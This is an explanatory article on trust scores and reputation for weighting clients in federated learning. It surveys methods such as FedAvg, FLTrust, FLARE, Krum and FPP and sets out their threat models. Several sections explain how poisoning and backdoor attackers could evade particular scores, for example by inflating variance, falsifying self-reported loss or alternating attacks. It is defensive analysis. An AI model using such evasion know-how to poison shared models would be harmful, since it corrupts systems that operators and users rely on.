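# Behaviour-based trust scores for weighting clients in federated learning, and whether they need a threat model

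## How federated averaging works and where a trust score enters it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations that own them. Each participant, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the change in the model's parameters. The server merges these changes into one shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training data but much of it is too private to copy to a data centre. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, list Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and the credit-risk models of the Chinese bank WeBank as systems that use federated learning. They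 distinguish cross-device deployments, where thousands to billions of phones or watches take turns, from cross-silo deployments, where at most about a hundred banks or hospitals all take part in every round.

Because the data never leave the clients, the server cannot check whether a client trained on good data, or trained at all. It can only observe what clients send and how they behave. A behaviour-based trust score turns those observations into a number that sets how much each client's contribution counts. Much of the security work on federated learning starts instead with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do.

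### One round of training

At round $t$ the server holds the shared model, a long vector of parameters $w^t$. It picks some clients at random and sends each of them $w^t$. Client $k$ makes a few passes of gradient descent over its own $n_k$ examples, which means adjusting the parameters step by step in the direction that lowers the model's error, and ends up with a local model $w_k^{t+1}$. It returns its update, the difference $\Delta_k^t = w_k^{t+1} - w^t$. The last step is aggregation, where the server combines the updates into one change to the shared model. In federated averaging, or FedAvg, each client counts in proportion to its data:

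$$w^{t+1} = w^t + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k^t, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k,$$

where both sums run over the clients in that round. McMahan and colleagues wrote the rule as an average of local models. The weights add up to one, so the two forms give the same result.

FedAvg begins every round by sending every client the same parameters $w^t$, because averaging networks that started from different values can produce a bad model. McMahan and colleagues found this when they trained two digit-recognition networks from different random starting values and averaged their parameters. When both networks started from the same values, the average had a much lower error on the full training set than either network alone.

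The weights $n_k/n$ match the operator's goal, which is to minimise the model's average error on all the examples pooled together. If $F_k(w)$ is the model's average error on client $k$'s data, that pooled error is $\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w)$. Any other set of weights, including one that comes from trust scores, therefore trains the model towards a somewhat different objective. If the down-weighted clients were honest, this moves training away from the operator's goal.

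The size of this harm depends on how much the clients' data differ. If examples were assigned to clients at random, each $F_k$ would match the pooled error on average. This is the IID (independent and identically distributed) case. Real clients hold non-IID data, drawn from different distributions. Each phone, for example, holds what one person types. McMahan and colleagues define the non-IID setting as one where $F_k$ may be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the pooled error. In that setting, an honest client's update can point in a different direction from every other client's.

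*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews fourteen federated-learning platforms from companies and universities. All of them offer FedAvg, some alongside other algorithms, but only three list any aggregation rule that resists bad updates.

### Multiplying the data share by a score

Write $s_k^t$ for client $k$'s trust score in round $t$, usually a number between 0 and 1. The basic trust-weighted average multiplies each client's data share by its score and rescales the weights so that they again add up to one:

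$$w^{t+1} = w^t + \frac{\sum_k s_k^t\, n_k\, \Delta_k^t}{\sum_k s_k^t\, n_k}.$$

The score $s_k^t$ is computed from one or more behavioural signals, which are quantities measured for a client in one round, such as its update's error on validation data, the update's similarity to other updates, or the client's response time. A score that carries over from round to round and is revised after each new observation is a reputation. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) scores each update from scratch by comparing it with one that the server computes on its own small, clean dataset, while *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) keeps a reputation and uses it in the formula above.

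A small example shows what the score does. Clients A, B and C train a model with a single parameter, and only C is dishonest.

| Client | Examples | Update | FedAvg weight | Trust score | Trust-weighted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | +1.0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.488 |
| B | 100 | +1.2 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.488 |
| C | 50 | −10 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.024 |

Clients A and B alone would move the parameter by +1.10. FedAvg with all three clients moves it by −1.12, in the wrong direction, although C holds only a fifth of the data. With the trust scores, FedAvg moves it by +0.83, about three quarters as far as A and B alone would.

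But if C's score stays at 0.1 and C sends −90 instead of −10, the trust-weighted result is −1.12 again. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved more generally that if the server takes any fixed weighted sum of the updates with non-zero weights, a single client that knows the other updates can solve for the update that makes the sum any vector it likes. They add that the server could prevent this by setting that client's weight to zero, but only if it can detect which client is bad. A trust score is an attempt to detect this. It works to the extent that the score falls as the update gets worse, or that something else limits the update's size. Younesi and colleagues also limit the size, by shrinking any update whose length exceeds the median length in the round. In the example, this cuts C's update to −1.2, however large it was, and the trust-weighted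 move becomes +1.04.

*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) gives a trust-weighted rule that omits the rescaling in the denominator and applies to whole models instead of updates. With the scores in the table, the weights in that rule would add up to 0.82, so every parameter would shrink by 18% in one round, before counting any change from the clients' training. Rescaling prevents this, but it also means that only the ratios between scores matter. If all three clients score 0.1, the rescaled formula reduces to FedAvg, and the server applies the averaged update at full size despite the low scores.

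*FedAgain* (2026), a method for recognising kidney stones in endoscope images, weights clients by normalised trust instead of data share. *FedMHAR* (2026), a method for recognising physical activity from sensors, blends trust with data share and sets a minimum trust value so that no client drops out entirely.

### What can be wrong with client C

Client C might be unreliable, answering late, dropping out or taking part so rarely that its updates are of little use. It might be faulty and unintentionally send bad numbers because of a broken sensor, wrong labels or a software bug. Or it might be malicious, meaning someone controls it and wants to change the model. McMahan and colleagues mentioned clients that never respond or send corrupted updates, but left them for later work.

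Distributed computing has long treated all of these together, using the term "Byzantine" for a client that may send anything at all. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation, bad connections and coordinated attacks. This broad definition is useful because a guarantee against arbitrary messages covers both bugs and attacks. Some authors, including Chen and colleagues, use "Byzantine attack" more narrowly, for attacks that aim to degrade the whole model. Blanchard and colleagues even list biases in how the data are spread over the machines as a cause of Byzantine failure. On that reading, an honest hospital with unusual patients is a failed client, and its operator would hardly want a trust score to treat it as one.

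The cause of a bad update matters more when a trust score runs over many rounds than it does in a single round. Unlike a broken thermometer, an attacker can respond to losing weight by behaving well for a while and then attacking again.

*GShield* (2025) uses the standard names for the two kinds of attack, data poisoning and model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the client's training data and lets the client train normally. Label flipping is the classic case. With ten classes, for example, the attacker relabels every example of class 0 as 9, every 1 as 8, and so on. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself. Cao and colleagues point out that a model poisoner can imitate any data poisoning attack by computing the update that the poisoned data would have produced. A data poisoner can't imitate every model poisoning attack, because real training only produces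 updates that some dataset could generate. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\max(x,y)$, whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so only a model poisoner can submit any other value.

Some attackers want to make the model worse on inputs in general, which is called an untargeted attack, while others use a targeted attack to produce particular errors without affecting anything else. In a backdoor attack, which is a targeted attack, the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small logo in the corner of a picture, and then gives the label the attacker chose. Averaging tends to dilute a backdoor, so in the scaling attack that Cao and colleagues describe, the malicious clients multiply their updates by a large factor before sending them. A successful backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged, so a score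 based only on that accuracy gives very little evidence of the backdoor.

### The parts of a threat model

A full threat model answers six questions. The attacker's goal is the first, and the distinctions just drawn mostly settle it.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A data poisoner may never see the shared model, whereas a model poisoner sees it every time the server selects one of its clients. *FLAegis* (2025), a defence with a clearly stated threat model, assumes that malicious clients can see one another's updates but not those of honest clients. Cao and colleagues test against an attacker who sees everything, including the aggregation rule. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and chooses their behaviour accordingly.

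Capability covers what the attacker can alter (data or updates), whether malicious clients can coordinate, and whether the server is honest. FLAegis assumes the server is trustworthy, as do most papers in this literature.

Published assumptions differ most on the share of clients the attacker controls. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) listed a reasonable figure as an open question. Shejwalkar and colleagues found attack papers assuming up to 25% and defence papers up to 50%. For Gboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues set their own ceilings for cross-device systems at 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device.

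Identity concerns whether one attacker can pose as many clients (a Sybil attack) or return under a new name after losing its reputation. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) requires the set of Byzantine clients to stay fixed during training, and suggests registering all participants in advance to prevent such impersonation.

Finally, timing is when and how often the attacker gets to act. Random client selection does much to limit this. If the server picks 10% of clients each round, the chance that it picks a particular client five times in a row is one in 100,000. Chen and colleagues also calculate that an attacker would have to control 71 of 100 clients to have a 99% chance of controlling at least four of the ten picked in a round. A server that favours high-scoring clients during selection, as FLARE's does, loses some of this protection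 against attackers who have earned a good reputation.

These choices can reverse a conclusion. Blanchard and colleagues' proof implies that one bad client can wreck plain averaging, while Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging "highly robust" in practice. Both can be right, because the proof assumes an attacker who is present in the round and knows every other update. With 50 clients per round and one in 10,000 compromised, an attacker is present in about one round in 200. Even so, "highly robust" seems generous, because model poisoning at that share lowered accuracy on a handwriting dataset from 83.4% to 73.4%. Data poisoning at ten times the share lowered accuracy by two points.

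### Three rules and the number each one needs

A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with something that outliers can't drag very far. Three of them recur throughout the literature.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of the clients' updates for each parameter separately. In the example it gives +1.0. The operator doesn't have to specify the number of attackers, but the rule is only safe while a majority of clients are honest, because otherwise the middle value might not lie between two honest values.

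The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. With $m$ clients, it discards the largest and smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values and averages the rest:

$$\text{trimmed mean}_\beta = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)m}\sum_{x \in U} x,$$

where $U$ is the set of values that remain. The operator must choose $\beta$, below one half, and it must be at least the share of malicious clients. With one value off each end, the example again gives +1.0.

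Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, keeps one client's whole update and drops all the others. It gives each update $\Delta_i$ a score

$$q_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $m-f-2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$, and it selects the update with the lowest score. Here $f$ is the number of Byzantine clients to tolerate, and the operator has to state it. The original guarantee requires $2f+2<m$. A hundred clients can include 48 bad ones, but three clients can include none, so Krum offers no guarantee for the example above. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slight variant that works whenever $f<m/2$, and would pick A or B here. It still needs $f$.

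Discarding so much lowers accuracy when data are non-IID. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison on an image dataset with 1,000 clients, plain averaging and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy, the median 84.2% and Krum 46.9%.

All three rules treat each round independently of the previous one, and each depends on an assumed limit on the number of attackers, set before training starts. A trust score's formula contains neither $f$ nor $\beta$ and uses only each client's observed behaviour. *Tri-LLM Cooperative Federated Zero-Shot Intrusion Detection with Semantic Disagreement and Trust-Aware Aggregation* (2026) accordingly places its trust weighting between FedAvg and defences that model Byzantine behaviour explicitly. Younesi and colleagues, whose score is among the more elaborate ones, still assume that fewer than half the clients are bad and that none can forge an identity. Their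 method therefore has a threat model, and is at most attack-agnostic, meaning that it isn't tuned to one particular attack.

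## Choosing which client behaviour to measure

The protection a trust score gives depends almost entirely on which client behaviour it measures. A server can test an update on its own data, compare it with other clients' updates, compare it with the same client's earlier updates, or ignore the update's contents and record when the client responds. Each option requires the server to have access to different information, and each misses some kind of bad client.

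### Testing updates on the server's own data

The most direct signal is the change in error that an update produces. If the server holds a validation set $V$, and $L_V(w)$ is the loss of model $w$ on it (a number that rises with the model's errors), then

$$a_k^t = L_V(w^t) - L_V(w^t + \Delta_k^t)$$

is positive when client $k$'s update improves the model. The server needs labelled data for the task, access to each individual update, and one evaluation per client per round.

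*Trust-Based Incentive Mechanisms in Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning Systems* (Shrestha, 2026) makes this signal part of a weighted sum, $T_i = \alpha A_i + \beta C_i + \gamma D_i + \delta U_i$. The terms stand for accuracy, consistency over rounds, data quality inferred from past updates, and frequency of participation. The server accepts an update only if it doesn't lower accuracy and its similarity score is at least 0.2. The framework is theoretical and has no experiments, so the thresholds are only suggestions. A backdoor easily passes the accuracy condition, which also looks too strict for non-IID data. A client that holds two of ten classes will often make the model worse at the other eight, even if averaging its update with everyone else's would help.

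FLTrust uses the server's data to obtain a reference direction. Each round, the server trains on its clean, hand-collected data, called the root dataset, and gets an update $\Delta_0$ of its own. It scores each client by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones, and sets negative values to zero:

$$s_k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert\, \lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}\right).$$

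It then rescales every update to the length of its own and takes the weighted average:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_k s_k} \sum_k s_k\, \frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\, \Delta_k .$$

Suppose three updates have similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.3. Negative similarities are set to zero, so the scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0, and dividing by their sum gives weights of about 0.57, 0.43 and 0. Without this step, the third client would get a weight of about −0.27. The server would then subtract a fraction of that client's update, so the client would still influence the model. If all the similarities are negative, the weights are undefined and the server has to skip the round.

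Rescaling prevents a client from gaining influence by sending a longer update. It also stretches very short updates to full length, which amplifies any noise they contain. The weights do not depend on each client's share of the data.

An update of length 1 with a similarity of 0.8 has a component of 0.8 along the server's direction, but it still has one of 0.6 at right angles to it, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. That second component might be knowledge that the server's small dataset lacks, which is the reason for training on clients' data. It might also be a backdoor, and the score would be the same. Cao and colleagues report that FLTrust works well with fewer than 100 root examples as long as their distribution isn't too far from that of the clients' combined data, which is hard for an operator to check without seeing that data.

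### Benchmark error and contribution scores

*FedAgain* needs no server data, because each client does the testing. Before it trains, client $k$ measures the loss $E_k$ of the incoming shared model on its own validation data, which the paper calls the benchmark error. After training, the server measures how far the client's parameters have moved, $D_k = \lVert \Delta_k \rVert$. The trust score is

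$$s_k = \frac{1}{E_k D_k + \varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.001 .$$

In the paper's example, one client has an error of 0.25 and a divergence of 0.8, and another has 0.5 and 0.6. The products are 0.2 and 0.3, so the first client gets about 1.5 times the weight of the second.

This makes sense for a method meant to handle hospitals with blurred or badly lit images. But neither factor measures whether an update is useful. A client that returns the shared model unchanged has zero divergence and scores 1,000, compared with about 5.0 and 3.3 for the two clients in the example. If it joined them, it would get 99.2% of the weight, and training would almost stop.

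A contribution score measures the difference that one client makes to the group's result. The simplest version compares the model with and without that client's update, but this undervalues clients with similar data. Suppose client A alone would raise accuracy by 10 points, client B alone would also raise it by 10, and both together would raise it by 12. Removing either one costs only 2 points. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages a client's marginal contribution over every order in which the $m$ clients could join:

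$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \not\ni k} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[U(S \cup \{k\}) - U(S)\bigr],$$

where $U(S)$ is the benefit from group $S$. A and B each get $(10+2)/2 = 6$ points. An exact calculation needs a value of $U$ for every possible group, which means 1,024 values for ten clients and over a million for twenty.

Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CHG*, avoid this cost by choosing a $U$ for which the Shapley value has a closed formula. Each client uploads the gradient $g_k$ of its network's last layer and its training loss $h_k$, which they call hardness. The server multiplies them to get $x_k = h_k g_k$ and defines

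$$U(S) = \lVert \bar{x} \rVert^2 - \lVert \bar{x}_S - \bar{x} \rVert^2,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average over everyone and $\bar{x}_S$ the average over the group. The idea is that a client with flipped labels keeps a high loss, because its labels contradict what the shared model learns from everyone else. Multiplying by the loss should therefore make such a client easier to separate from the rest.

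Che and colleagues criticise similarity scores for rewarding conformity, which penalises honest clients with rare data. The same criticism applies to their own $U$, which is highest when a group's average equals the overall average. This makes $U$ closer to a measure of agreement, scaled by loss, than to a measure of usefulness.

Experiments by Che and colleagues show that contribution scoring isn't safe to use alone. They trained an image classifier with ten clients, two of which relabelled dogs as cats. Over the last 30 rounds, the attack succeeded 47.1% of the time with no defence and 67.3% of the time with contribution scoring alone, which left the model recognising almost no dogs. They explain that the malicious clients earned high scores early in training. The formula suggests how this could happen, because clients with a high loss have the longest vectors and so pull $\bar{x}$ towards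 themselves. When the server filtered out suspicious updates by other means before applying the scores, the attack's success rate fell to 18.8%, compared with 33.1% for the filters alone.

### Agreement with the other clients

To measure agreement, the server needs to see all the individual updates but needs no data. The usefulness of the measure depends on the reference that updates are compared with. One of the filters in Secure-CHG computes the cosine similarity between each update and the average update, and excludes clients with a negative value. In the earlier example with one parameter, clients A, B and C sent +1.0, +1.2 and −10. Their plain average is −2.6, so this filter would exclude the honest clients A and B and keep C. Comparing against the median, which is +1.0, would exclude C and keep A and B.

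Younesi and colleagues use a standardised distance from the mean as the second of FLARE's three signals:

$$d_i = \sqrt{\sum_j \frac{(\Delta_{ij} - \mu_j)^2}{v_j}}, \qquad r_{i,2} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d_i \le 2.5 \\ e^{-0.5\,(d_i - 2.5)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $j$ runs over the model's parameters, and $\mu_j$ and $v_j$ are the mean and variance of the clients' values for parameter $j$. Implementers will need to rescale the distance. If the variances come from the same round, each term in the sum averages 1. The smallest network in the paper has 431,000 parameters, so a typical honest update would have a distance of about 656 and a score of practically zero. Dividing the distance by the square root of the number of parameters brings its typical value down to 1, which the threshold of 2.5 presumably assumes.

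Even then, attackers can avoid detection by inflating the variance. If two clients out of ten send the same enormous update, the variance grows so much that their own rescaled distance is only about 2, and both get a perfect score. Clipping still limits how far those updates can move the model.

Che and colleagues describe another problem, which they call late-stage failure. They argue that all updates shrink as the model converges, and a patient attacker can keep its own within the same range. In their dog-and-cat test, Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several central updates, ended with an attack success rate of 42.0%, not much better than no defence. Their theoretical argument treats honest updates near convergence as random noise around zero, which suits IID clients but not non-IID ones. With non-IID data, each client can keep pulling the model strongly towards its own data,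 because only the average of the updates has to approach zero.

### Performance or consensus

Bouchiha and Blanc (2026), in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, argue that trust should not depend on performance at all. In their setting, anyone can sign up as a worker for a training task, and reputation helps decide who gets selected for later tasks. Their method, R2CFL, first replaces each update with an average of itself and its nearest neighbours. Multi-Krum then selects the most central of these smoothed updates, 13 out of 20 in most of their tests. A worker's score for the round is

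$$C_i = \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(-\frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{q_i - \text{median}(q)}{\text{MAD}(q)}\right) + (1-\alpha)\,R_i ,$$

where $R_i$ is 1 if Multi-Krum selected the worker and 0 if it didn't, $q_i$ measures how far the worker's update is from the others, $\text{MAD}$ is the median absolute deviation, $\tau$ sets the sensitivity, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that returns values between 0 and 1. A few extreme values can't move the median and the MAD very far, so this avoids the problem with the mean.

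Bouchiha and Blanc compared R2CFL with AutoDFL, an earlier system that scores each update by how much it improves accuracy and reduces loss. Six of the 20 workers were malicious. The table gives the share of malicious updates that each system rejected.

| Attack | Data | AutoDFL (performance) | R2CFL (consensus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Photographs, non-IID | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Backdoor (Neurotoxin) | Photographs, IID | 93.1% | 99.3% |
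| Backdoor (Neurotoxin) | Photographs, non-IID | 54.2% | 99.0% |
| Backdoor (Neurotoxin) | Traffic signs, IID | 18.3% | 96.0% |

AutoDFL and R2CFL both catch an attack that damages the model's overall performance. The backdoor barely affects accuracy, so AutoDFL has much less evidence of it. R2CFL can still detect the malicious updates because they lie far enough from the others.

Consensus also rejects honest updates. In the backdoor tests, R2CFL rejected 22–26% of them and AutoDFL 24–31%. Much of this follows from keeping a fixed number of updates. With no attackers, Multi-Krum on its own still rejected 35% of workers because it keeps only 13 of the 20, and R2CFL rejected 19%. Keeping 13 is sensible when six of the 20 workers are malicious, but an operator wouldn't know that number. Multi-Krum's distance calculation also uses $f$, the assumed number of attackers. A score built on this kind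 of consensus therefore depends on an assumption about how many attackers there are, which trust scores seemed to avoid.

Bouchiha and Blanc also report that honest and malicious workers end up with very different reputations, but this evidence is weaker. They simulated the reputations, assuming that in every round the system detects malicious workers at the rate it achieved during attacks. In the backdoor tests, the attackers were active only in rounds 60 to 80 and looked honest the rest of the time.

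Performance measures what the operator wants. It can credit a client who disagrees with everyone else and is right, and it can work even when most clients are bad. Consensus needs no validation data, and it can detect attacks that leave accuracy unchanged. It fails if most updates are bad, and it can also fail if many honest clients share a fault, such as the same miscalibrated camera. An operator with representative data has good reason to use both, since they miss different problems. But requiring clients to pass both tests will exclude more honest ones, so it is better to combine the two as weights than as successive filters.

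### Consistency with the client's own past

To measure consistency, the server has to recognise each client from one round to the next and store a summary of its earlier updates. FLARE's first signal is

$$r_{i,1}^t = 0.7\, r_{i,1}^{t-1} + 0.3\, \cos\!\left(\Delta_i^t,\ \bar{\Delta}_i^{t-1}\right),$$

where $\bar{\Delta}_i^{t-1}$ is a moving average of the client's own past updates, and the 0.7 smooths the signal over rounds. Younesi and colleagues call it performance consistency, and when they discuss their label-flipping results they describe it as monitoring the effect of updates on held-out performance. The formula doesn't measure performance. They also describe the moving average as one of past benign updates, but the server can't know which updates were benign before it has scored them.

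Consistency is evidence that a client has stayed the same, but it doesn't show that the client is honest. Suppose a client flips its labels from the first round onwards. Its updates keep pushing the model in the same harmful direction, so each might have a similarity of 0.9 with the client's past average, and the signal settles at 0.9. An honest client with equally steady updates also settles at 0.9. Then the honest client's data change, and its next update is perpendicular to its past average. Its signal drops to $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.63$, while the attacker's stays at 0.9. If the attacker started sending honest updates, its signal would fall too.

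The signal does help with a client that behaves well until someone takes it over, because the takeover usually changes the direction of its updates. How well this works depends on how steady honest clients' updates are, and the sources disagree on this. Younesi and colleagues found that 95% of honest updates had a cosine similarity above 0.85 after convergence. If honest updates near convergence were random noise, as Che and colleagues assume, their similarity to past updates would be close to zero. Non-IID data may explain the high figure, since each client would pull the model towards its own data in every round. An operator should measure this similarity on known honest clients before giving the signal much weight.

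### Participation and response times

FLARE's third signal ignores the content of the updates:

$$r_{i,3}^t = 0.7\, p_i^t + 0.3\, \frac{1}{1 + v_i},$$

where $p_i^t$ is the share of recent rounds in which the client took part and $v_i$ is the variance of its response times. The server needs only a log of who answered and when. Younesi and colleagues include the signal to penalise clients that rarely take part or answer erratically, which could also be a sign of an attacker who acts only now and then.

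The second term depends on the unit of time. A variance of 4 square seconds gives $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$, but the same variance is 4 million in square milliseconds, which makes the term almost zero. The first term depends on which rounds $p$ counts. If it counts every round, a client that the server invites to one round in ten can score at most $0.07 + 0.3 = 0.37$, however reliable it is. Because FLARE's server prefers to select clients with a good reputation, those clients would also gain more reputation just by being selected. The count should therefore cover only rounds to which the server invited the client.

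This signal can identify an unreliable client, but it is poor evidence of malice because it gives a perfect score to an attacker with a fast, stable machine and a lower one to an honest person with an old phone and a bad connection. In Younesi and colleagues' tests, removing the signal lowered accuracy by 2.8% on average, compared with 4.2% for the consistency signal and 5.6% for the distance signal.

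### Numbers that clients report about themselves

Clients report their own benchmark error in FedAgain and their own hardness in Secure-CHG. The server has no copy of a client's data and can't repeat the measurement, so a client can report any number. In FedAgain, a client that reports zero error scores 1,000 whatever update it sends. Alongside the two clients in the earlier example, it would control 99.2% of the new model. In Secure-CHG, a high loss is supposed to expose a malicious client, but the client reports that loss itself.

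Even FedAvg weights each client by a self-reported number, the count of examples $n_k$ it trained on, which the server normally can't verify. FLARE multiplies a client's reputation by $n_k$, so a client can cancel out a tenfold drop in reputation by claiming ten times as many examples.

Cryptography can solve part of this problem. Bouchiha and Blanc discuss VerifBFL, a system in which clients prove that they computed their accuracy correctly without revealing their data. They point out that a client can still tamper with the data first, for example by adding a backdoor, because the proof covers only the calculation.

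### When the server sees only the sum

Updates can reveal a lot about the data behind them, and researchers have reconstructed training examples from shared gradients. Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing any individual update. Clients add random masks that cancel out in the sum. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. Take A, B and C again, with updates of 1.0, 1.2 and −10. If A and B share the number 7, A and C share −3, and B and C share 5, the server receives:

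- from A: $1.0 + 7 - 3 = 5.0$
- from B: $1.2 - 7 + 5 = -0.8$
- from C: $-10 + 3 - 5 = -12.0$

The total is −7.8, the same as for the original updates. Real systems use much larger masks, so the individual values look random. This removes most of the signals a trust score could use.

| Signal | What the server needs | Available from the sum alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one client's update on loss | Validation data, each update | No |
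| Similarity to the server's own update | Root dataset, each update | No |
| Agreement with other clients | All individual updates | No |
| Consistency with the client's past | That client's updates over time | No |
| Loss reported by the client | A truthful client | Yes |
| Participation and response time | A log | Yes |
| Loss of the combined model | Validation data or client reports | Yes, but only for the whole group |

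Assumpcao and Villas (2025), in *Fast, Private, and Protected*, build a reputation from the last of these signals. Their method, FPP, works as follows in their experiments with 12 clients:

1. The server draws nine clients, favouring those with a high reputation, and sends them the current model.
2. Each of them reports the model's loss on its own data, and the server averages the nine values.
3. If the average is more than 1.25 times that of the last approved model, the server goes back to that model and multiplies the reputation of everyone who trained in the previous round by 0.85. Otherwise it approves the new model and multiplies their reputations by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1.
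4. The six clients with the highest loss train next, because the model has most to learn from them.

In FPP, reputation affects a client's chance of selection, not the weight of its update. When a client reports a high loss, FPP selects it for the next round, whereas FedAgain would reduce its weight.

If one of the six clients in a bad round is malicious, the other five lose 15% of their reputation too. Assumpcao and Villas expect the honest clients to recover in later rounds while the attacker's reputation keeps falling. With one attacker among 12 clients and purely random selection, an honest client would train alongside the attacker in 45% of its rounds, and its gains would slightly outweigh its losses. With two attackers, at least one would be present in 73% of its rounds, and its reputation would fall over time. The attackers' reputations would fall faster, so the odds of selection would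 still shift against them, but the server would have to discard many rounds of training first.

The same quick recovery helps an attacker. Since $0.85 \times 1.2 = 1.02$, one good round makes up for a bad one, and a client that attacks every second time it trains keeps returning to full reputation. An attacker can also avoid detection by raising the loss 24% each time, because every approved model becomes the new baseline. FPP still depends on self-reported loss, so if eight clients report a loss of 1, the ninth can cancel a good round by reporting more than 3.25. Reporting a high loss also gets it chosen as one of the six clients that train.

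In a simple test with one client in 12 sending random noise, Assumpcao and Villas found that FPP reached close to 80% accuracy on synthetic data, about the same as the trimmed mean, while FedAvg failed completely. Unlike a backdoor, however, a noise attack is easy to see in the average loss.

### Scoring updates that contain privacy noise

FLARE instead lets the server see individual updates after each client has added random noise to its own. This is local differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can infer about a client's data from the update it sends. The client first clips its update to a maximum length $C$, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every parameter. The server computes all its scores from the noisy updates, so it has to distinguish attacks from noise.

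This is very difficult in a large model. With $d$ parameters, the noise has a length of about $\sigma C\sqrt{d}$. For the network with 431,000 parameters and $\sigma = 1$, that is about 656 times $C$, the maximum length of the update. Two noisy copies of the same full-length update would have a cosine similarity of about $1/(1+\sigma^2 d)$, which is practically zero. To keep the similarity at 0.5, $\sigma$ would have to be about 0.0015, and noise that weak offers almost no formal privacy.

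Younesi and colleagues report that removing the privacy step lowered accuracy by 1.8% on average, and they conclude that privacy and robustness don't conflict in their design. That seems unlikely to hold with strong noise. The server also can't force a malicious client to add noise. If honest clients add a lot of it and an attacker sends the same update without noise every round, the honest clients' consistency signals fall to around zero, while the attacker's approaches 1.

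## Building a running score and turning it into aggregation weights

One round gives little evidence about a client, because an honest client's phone may have trained on an unusual batch of photographs, and an attacker may have chosen that round to behave well. The server therefore combines evidence from many rounds into a running score, and needs a rule to turn that score into the client's share of the aggregated update. Let $e_t$ be the evidence about a client from round $t$, a number from 0 (bad) to 1 (good) computed from whichever behavioural signals the server uses.

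### The exponential moving average

The commonest rule keeps part of the old score and adds part of the new evidence:

$$r_t = a\,r_{t-1} + (1-a)\,e_t .$$

The memory factor $a$ lies between 0 and 1. Evidence from $j$ rounds ago has weight $(1-a)a^j$, which shrinks by the same proportion every round. The score's half-life, the time evidence takes to lose half its weight, is $\ln(0.5)/\ln(a)$ rounds. A factor of 0.5 gives a half-life of one round, 0.9 gives 6.6 rounds and 0.95 gives 13.5.

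Suppose five clients with equal amounts of data all have a score of 1, and one of them then produces evidence of 0 in every round. If the server weights clients in proportion to their scores, that client's share of the total weight starts at 20% and falls as follows.

| Bad rounds | Score, $a=0.9$ | Weight | Score, $a=0.5$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 18.4% | 0.500 | 11.1% |
| 2 | 0.810 | 16.8% | 0.250 | 5.9% |
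| 4 | 0.656 | 14.1% | 0.063 | 1.5% |
| 7 | 0.478 | 10.7% | 0.008 | 0.2% |

With $a=0.9$, the score first drops below one half after seven rounds, when the client still has more than half its original weight. The weight takes 31 rounds to fall below 1%, compared with five rounds for $a=0.5$. Measured by its summed weights over the whole decline, the client has as much influence as in about ten rounds of plain averaging, compared with about 1.2 rounds for $a=0.5$.

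Short memory makes honest clients' scores less stable. Suppose an honest client's evidence is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, independently each round. Its score averages 0.9 for both values of $a$, but the standard deviation is 0.07 with $a=0.9$ and 0.17 with $a=0.5$. With $a=0.5$, a single round with evidence 0 cuts a perfect score to 0.5. Choosing $a$ is even harder when honest clients' data change over time.

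The half-life is measured in observations of a client, which may be much rarer than training rounds. When Younesi and colleagues tested FLARE, they trained for 200 rounds and selected 10 of 100 clients in each, so the server observed each client about 20 times on average. At that rate, a half-life of 6.6 observations lasts 66 rounds, a third of the training run.

### Beta reputation

A beta reputation keeps two counts for each client, $\alpha$ for good observations and $\beta$ for bad ones. The client's score is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The name comes from the beta distribution, which describes beliefs about an unknown probability after a given number of successes and failures. Both counts usually start at 1. This prior treats every probability of good behaviour as equally likely and gives a new client a score of 0.5.

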